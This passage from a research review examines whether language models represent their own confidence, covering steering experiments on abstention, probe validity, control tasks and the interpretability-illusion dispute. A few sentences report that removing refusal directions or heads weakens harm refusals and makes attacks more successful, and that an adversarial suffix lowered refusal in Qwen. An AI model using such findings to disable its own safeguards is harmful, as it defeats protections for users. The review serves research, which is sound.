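$$m = \max(C_1, C_2, C_3, C_4) - C_{\text{abstain}},$$

where each $C$ is the model's probability for an option. They subtracted the mean activation for 25 low-margin questions from the mean for 25 high-margin ones, using only questions that the model had answered correctly. They then added or subtracted this vector at the last token of new prompts. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. These pushes were only 6% as long as the activations, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

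It is less clear that the vector represents confidence. The margin includes the probability of abstaining, which averaged 0.12 in the high-margin group and 0.27 in the low-margin group. The vector is therefore partly a direction for choosing the fifth option, and would be expected to affect abstention. The prompt also warned that some questions might have no correct option, so choosing the fifth may sometimes have meant "none of these" instead of "I don't know".

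Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the four answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a choice. The 67% is weak support for their account, because Gemma 3 picks whichever option has the highest probability, so steering could hardly change its choice without shifting probability between abstaining and the answers. Steering also changed abstention in Kumaran's experiment on Gemma 4, which is a cleaner test because he computed the confidence vector before the model was given any option to abstain. Together, the two experiments make it likely that confidence influences abstention, though the size of the effect in Gemma 3 probably overstates confidence's role.

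Abstention seems to follow confidence more than correctness. Gemma 3's activations before it answered predicted correctness only weakly (AUROC 0.59). After accounting for the model's stated confidence and option probabilities, the remaining correctness signal in those activations predicted abstention about as well as chance (AUROC 0.51). Similarly, in the Karpathy case, the model answered because the name was familiar.

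Models can also adjust how often they abstain on instruction, but not precisely. Told to abstain whenever its confidence was below a given threshold, GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Given the same instruction, Gemma 3 abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the researchers had to reword the prompt to get a usable range of behaviour.

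### Abstention and refusal of harm

Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default unless signs of familiarity suppress that tendency, whereas it refuses for safety when features for specific dangers activate more general features for harmful requests. Lindsey and colleagues describe the two circuits separately and do not test whether they share later features.

Son and colleagues tested directly for a shared mechanism, using the matched prompts that gave cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 between the two kinds of refusal. A probe trained to separate harmful requests from their harmless controls was 80–86% accurate at separating unanswerable questions from their answerable controls. A probe trained on the unanswerable questions was only 58–63% accurate on the harmful requests, where guessing would give 50%.

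The researchers infer that harm refusal relies more heavily on a shared refusal signal. Another explanation is that the probe learned to detect the invented names in the unanswerable questions. Such a probe would work very well on unanswerable questions and poorly on harmful requests, which is the observed pattern. The transfer from harm to missing knowledge is therefore stronger evidence that a shared signal exists than the asymmetry is for how much each behaviour depends on it.

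Steering by adding either direction generally made models decline more of both kinds of control prompt, which also suggests a shared signal, although the effect varied greatly between models. At the last layer, the shared part of the two directions favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between them separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". The shared part probably isn't just a common apology, because the two directions were most similar between a quarter and halfway through the network, well before the layers where Kazei found the signal for Qwen's opening words.

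Son and colleagues propose that models first commit to declining and then specify the reason. This order is doubtful, since a model must detect harm or missing knowledge before it has a reason to decline. Their main evidence is that projections onto a direction specific to missing knowledge separate the two kinds of refusal sharply in the last layers. But they did not adjust these projections for the length of the activations, which tends to grow from layer to layer, so part of the late separation may come from longer activations.

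Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found much less overlap in Qwen3-4B. They computed directions for harmful requests, unknown facts and ambiguous questions from pairs of prompts that differ in only one or two phrases. For example, they paired a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* with one about who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that doesn't exist. The most effective directions for harm and unknown facts had a cosine similarity of 0.19, which is about ten times the typical value for random directions in 2,560 dimensions but far below Son and colleagues' values. The two results are hard to compare because Itai and colleagues took the directions from different layers, while Son and colleagues reported the layer where the directions were most similar.

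Although the overlap was small, steering along one direction could change behaviour associated with another. Itai and colleagues asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. The unsteered model did not recall the character and gave no name. After they subtracted the harm direction, it named an actress who doesn't exist. Steering along the direction for unknown facts also changed how often the model refused harmful requests. The ambiguity direction affected abstention on unknown facts but not harm refusals, so the three directions do not all affect one another equally. This is consistent with Joad and colleagues' ablation in Gemma, where removing one safety direction stopped more than half of the refusals unrelated to safety but left many in place.

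Where abstention and harm refusal share machinery, a developer who steers a model to abstain less often could also weaken its refusals of harmful requests. Weakening harm refusals can also produce invented answers, as in the Susie Trenton example. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) found that many of the attention heads associated with hallucination were also associated with refusing harmful requests, and that disabling the refusal heads made attacks on the model more successful.

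## What linear separability does and does not show

Showing that a model represents its own confidence takes more than a linear probe that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The separation must hold for new examples, the probe must detect confidence rather than something correlated with it, and the model must use what the probe detects, including when no experimenter is changing its activations.

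### Separating coin flips

A flat boundary can separate almost any small set of points. In two dimensions, a straight line can separate any three points that don't all lie on one line, however they are labelled. The four corners of a square have 16 possible labellings, and a line can separate 14 of them. It fails only when every pair of neighbouring corners has different labels.

Thomas Cover published the general count in 1965. For $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, with no special alignments among them, the number of labellings that a flat boundary can separate is

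$$C(n, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{n-1}{k}.$$

If $n$ is at most $d + 1$, this equals $2^n$, the number of possible labellings. A probe on activations with 4,096 entries can therefore perfectly separate up to 4,097 examples whatever their labels. A researcher who labelled 500 questions "right" or "wrong" by tossing a coin would still get a perfect fit. The share of separable labellings drops from over 98% at 8,000 examples to one half at $2(d+1)$ = 8,194 and about 1% at 8,400.

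Testing on held-out examples exposes the coin-flip probe, because its AUROC there would be about 0.5. Reducing the number of dimensions also makes separation by chance less likely. The probes in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* use only 16 combinations of an activation's entries, and in 16 dimensions a linear boundary can separate every labelling of at most 17 points. Picking the best of 29 layers still inflates their scores slightly, so according to the paper, gains of a couple of percentage points may be due to this selection.

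### Control tasks

A held-out test is less informative when its examples share words or names with the training examples, because a probe can then succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained probes to predict those tags instead. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising the tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

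| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The neural network was no better than the linear probe at grammar, but it was much better at memorising, although the linear probe also memorised a great deal. The first layer gave slightly better accuracy than the second, possibly because words are easier to identify there, but the second gave better selectivity.

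Control tasks have problems of their own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they are unlike real language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that pure memorisation is the best way to solve them. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that did well on other tests scored 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared. The paper questions the method's assumption that activations can't already contain the information needed for a random task.

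Someone studying confidence could assign a random label to each person named in a set of questions and test whether a probe predicts those labels on new questions about the same people. If it does, a probe that seems to detect correctness might have only memorized which people the model knows about. Keeping all questions about a person in the same split would remove this shortcut.

### Difficulty as a stand-in

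A probe can also succeed on new questions by detecting something that only correlates with correctness. Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 easy questions and 30 of 100 hard ones.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 20 |
| Hard | 30 | 70 |

A probe that detects only difficulty gives every easy question one score and every hard question a lower one. There are 110 × 90 = 9,900 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer scores higher in 80 × 70 = 5,600 pairs and lower in 30 × 20 = 600. The other 3,700 pairs are ties, which count as half, so

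$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{5600 + 0.5 \times 3700}{9900} \approx 0.75.$$

More data of the same kind would only confirm this figure. Testing the probe on easy questions alone would show that the figure is misleading, because its AUROC on those questions is 0.5, no better than chance.

Real question sets have the same problem. On the 784 questions in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62% of those about well-known facts, 33% about obscure facts and 19.5% about recent events. A probe that detected only these three categories would predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.68. The text-only predictors and failed transfers in earlier studies show that many correctness probes depend on cues like these.

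Probes for truth can fail in a similar way. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe their earlier test of a probe that was over 80% accurate on simple statements without negations. When they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probe on some other negated sentences. They point out that "true" also coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and "accepted by most Westerners" on nearly any usable dataset, because researchers have to choose statements whose truth is settled.

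Confidence can be based on difficulty. A student who expects to fail a question because its subject is obscure is still assessing her own chances, and a model could do the same. A probe that detects difficulty is therefore compatible with self-assessment, but it would score the same if the activation represented only difficulty.

### Information that nothing reads

A model may also contain information that it never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a tiny example. Their network copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

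$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

A probe can read $x$ perfectly from the first unit, but the output doesn't depend on that unit, so changing it has no effect. The probe gives the same result on the third unit, which is the only one through which $x$ affects the output. Similarly, Kumaran and colleagues could decode confidence from Gemma's activations at tokens where steering had no effect.

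An intervention is the obvious way to tell such units apart, but it can mislead too. Makelov and colleagues patch activations along a direction, which means replacing the projection from one input with the projection from another and leaving the rest unchanged. They patch along the direction halfway between the first two units:

| Input | Patch from input 5 | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
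| 5 | None | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| 1 | None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| 1 | Along (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both patches make the network behave as if the input were 5. The latter works because its direction combines the first unit, which differs between the inputs but can't affect the output, with the second unit, which can affect the output but is 0 for every input the network receives. Patching along this direction sets the second unit to 2. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the patch creates a path to the output that the network doesn't normally use.

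Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model is given a sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John gives some milk to someone. The sentence stops before the recipient's name, and the model predicts "Mary", relying partly on the order of the names. They used distributed alignment search to train two directions for changing this prediction, one in the residual stream and one in the hidden units of an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

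| Patch | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Replacing the entire activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, removing the part that does not affect the relevant attention heads made little difference.

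### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these are facts about geometry, not illusions. They apply the test from GPT-2 to the third unit of the tiny network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the faithful direction. Changes along (0, −1, 2) also have no effect on the output, because the effects of the second and third units cancel. Removing every component that has no effect on the output turns (0, 0, 1) into (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the test seems to reject the correct direction.

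The counterexample depends on the length of the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues define patching for vectors of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length brings the output back to 5. But the supposedly illusory direction also passes after rescaling, so in this network the test can't distinguish a faithful direction from an illusory one. This is because the output depends on only one combination of the units, which makes the connected part of every direction a multiple of (0, 2, 1). Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is partly artificial here, since rotating the hidden units can swap which direction is faithful and which is illusory.

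The disagreement about GPT-2 is harder to settle with algebra. Wu and colleagues object that the MLP patch changed the model's prediction in only 4.2% of cases, and they conclude that it failed to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so one component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the prediction. They also acknowledge that the MLP layer may instead contain two signals about name order that normally cancel.

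Their best evidence against that interpretation is that they found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers. Since such a direction can be found even with random weights, finding one doesn't show what the model learned. Both groups found an effective direction in the residual stream, so they disagree more about what to call the method's failures than about where it succeeds.

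Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general test and avoid the word "illusion". They compare the effect of a learned direction with the effect of copying the whole activation, which involves no training. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the GPT-2 MLP layer, one direction has an effect of 46.7% and the whole activation has an effect of −8%, which implies about −55% from everything else.

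The training method explains most of this excess. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, keeps falling as a direction's effect grows, so training keeps increasing the effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way changed the model's judgement of a film review three times as much as replacing the entire review did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. Results were similar across 14 models at the last activation before the output. A large effect from a trained direction is therefore not extra evidence that the direction represents the concept.

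These problems matter less for much of the work on refusal and confidence. Most of those studies intervene in the residual stream, which every update to a token must pass through, and a difference-in-means direction is not trained to have an effect. The problems matter more for directions that researchers optimise to change behaviour, such as the refusal cones of Wollschläger and colleagues. They also matter for the finding that correctness occupies at most five causal dimensions, because Cho and colleagues base that limit on distributed alignment search alone. Steering shows only that one direction has an effect, and removing one direction can defeat a linear probe even if the model uses several.

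Other interventions can also give misleading results. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common methods produce activations unlike any that occur naturally. Some of these differences are harmless, but others can activate hidden paths that seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. Checking whether the changed activation looks normal only partly solves this problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted hidden paths in trained models and found that optimised interventions used them when they were easier than the intended ones. Moving the activations back towards their natural range only partly revealed these paths, and in one combination of model and task it did not reveal them at all.

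Evidence that a model normally uses a direction is stronger when it combines two tests. One changes the activation along the direction by an amount that occurs in normal use, and the other changes only the input. Arditi and colleagues ran the second kind of test on Qwen. When they added an adversarial suffix to the prompt, the activation along the refusal direction fell and the model refused less often.

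### Four claims about confidence

"The model knows when it is wrong" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The activations carry information about correctness | A probe predicts correctness on new questions better than chance |
| The model has an estimate of its own correctness | The signal is specific to this model and this answer, and it changes when the model's knowledge changes |
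| The estimate guides behaviour | Natural-sized changes to the signal alter choices such as abstaining or checking again |
| The model can report the estimate | The stated rating depends on the same signal |

The first claim is easy to satisfy. A detector of question length would do if the model fails more often on long questions.

The second claim needs more evidence than a better score. A signal about the model's own answer should distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, since the difficulty is then equal. It should also be specific to the model, predicting its successes better than another model's activations do. One direct test would be to teach a model a single new fact and see whether the signal rises for questions about that fact but stays the same for questions about equally obscure facts. The questions would be identical before and after, so only the model's knowledge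 could explain the change. The signal should also be reasonably consistent. If it assigns a 70% chance to Sydney being Australia's capital and an 80% chance to Canberra, it isn't a sensible estimate of either.

To support the third claim, steering must change more than the words "I'm not sure". If one state serves as the model's confidence estimate, lowering it should make several kinds of cautious behaviour more likely, such as abstaining, hedging and rechecking an answer. Existing experiments each cover one or two of these, mostly in different models. Steering must also preserve the model's access to what it has learned. If the model can no longer retrieve an answer, it will abstain more often for a reason unrelated to how it uses confidence.

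The fourth claim can be false even when the third is true. A model could abstain sensibly and still answer "100" whenever someone asks for a number, as Gemma 4 nearly always did on one question set. Good calibration doesn't prove the fourth claim, since a model can be well calibrated without assessing any particular answer. Kumaran and colleagues got better evidence by swapping activations between questions in Gemma 3, although the swaps may have transferred familiarity instead of an estimate of correctness.

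### When a state counts as a representation

In machine learning, "representation" often means any internal activation, so every model trivially has representations. Philosophers of cognitive science usually use the word more narrowly. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) gives the example of a rock and a thermometer, which can both carry information about temperature, although only the thermometer has the function of representing it.

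Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Her example of misrepresentation is a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, possibly because it took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation works only if the model represents parts of speech and got one wrong. Harding tests for use by removing the information and for misrepresentation by correcting it. For confidence, the misrepresentation test would be to find a confident mistake, lower the confidence signal to a suitable level, and see whether the model then abstains. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins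 Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same criteria to a network that judges whether inputs are the same, and attributes some of its wrong outputs to misrepresenting different inputs as equal.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for representation. The state must carry information about a feature, the system must be able to exploit that information, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in that behaviour. The information condition is very weak by itself, since it requires only that the mutual information be above zero. In the example with easy and hard questions, difficulty $D$ carries

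$$I(C, D) = H(C) - H(C \mid D) = 0.99 - 0.80 = 0.19 \text{ bits}$$

of information about correctness $C$, where $H$ is entropy measured in bits. A pure difficulty detector therefore passes.

The other conditions matter most, because something can carry information about a thing without representing it. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available where it was printed, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody's behaviour towards the ink depends on the map. Yetman does not require that behaviour to succeed. Someone who always holds the map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but still has a map. On this view, a badly calibrated confidence signal could be a real representation if it reliably controlled when a model abstains. Shea, another philosopher, describes representations similarly, as internal states that stand in exploitable relations to the world and interact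 in the service of a task. He also notes that there is no strong consensus about what representation is.

Herrmann and Levinstein ask for more because they are interested in belief. Their criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a state can meet them to different degrees. Uniformity means that the same method of reading the state works across subjects. Reversing the sign of a direction for some subjects counts as a different method, so the correctness probes that ranked answers backwards on a new dataset clearly fail this criterion. A model could still track truth piecemeal, but it would then have no single belief-like representation.

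Herrmann and Levinstein defend uniformity as a practical requirement, because a representation that works only where the answers are already known can't show what a model believes about anything else. The requirement may seem too demanding, since nothing guarantees that a model stores its beliefs in a form convenient for researchers, but Herrmann and Levinstein add that better methods could reveal a uniformity that simple probes miss.

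It is hard to test whether a model uses an internal state as a belief, because the effects of a belief depend on what the model is trying to do. A truthful model and a deceptive one would both perform better with more accurate beliefs, but they would give different answers. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for intelligible mistakes. If pushing a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes it recommend a newspaper in the rain, that is evidence that the model uses the representation as a belief. The equivalent for confidence would be a model that starts double-checking facts it normally states without checking.

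Some theories of belief do not require an internal representation. Decision theorists often derive beliefs from preferences between bets, and other philosophers attribute whatever beliefs make the best sense of what someone says and does. On such theories, failing to find a confidence direction would not show that a model lacks confidence. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein preferred to examine models' internals because they thought that models' behaviour was too limited and that models had no reason to care about winning a bet. The first reason is weaker now that models carry out long tasks on their own. Telling a model to abstain when its chance of being right is below a given level is also similar to offering it a bet, and GPT-4o responded to such instructions.

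The confidence state in Gemma 3 meets Harding's and Yetman's criteria fairly well. It carries some information about correctness, it affects the rating the model gives, and it can be wrong. Calling it a belief about the model's own accuracy is much harder to justify, because nobody has shown that it stays consistent when the question is reworded or that it can be read along the same direction across subjects.
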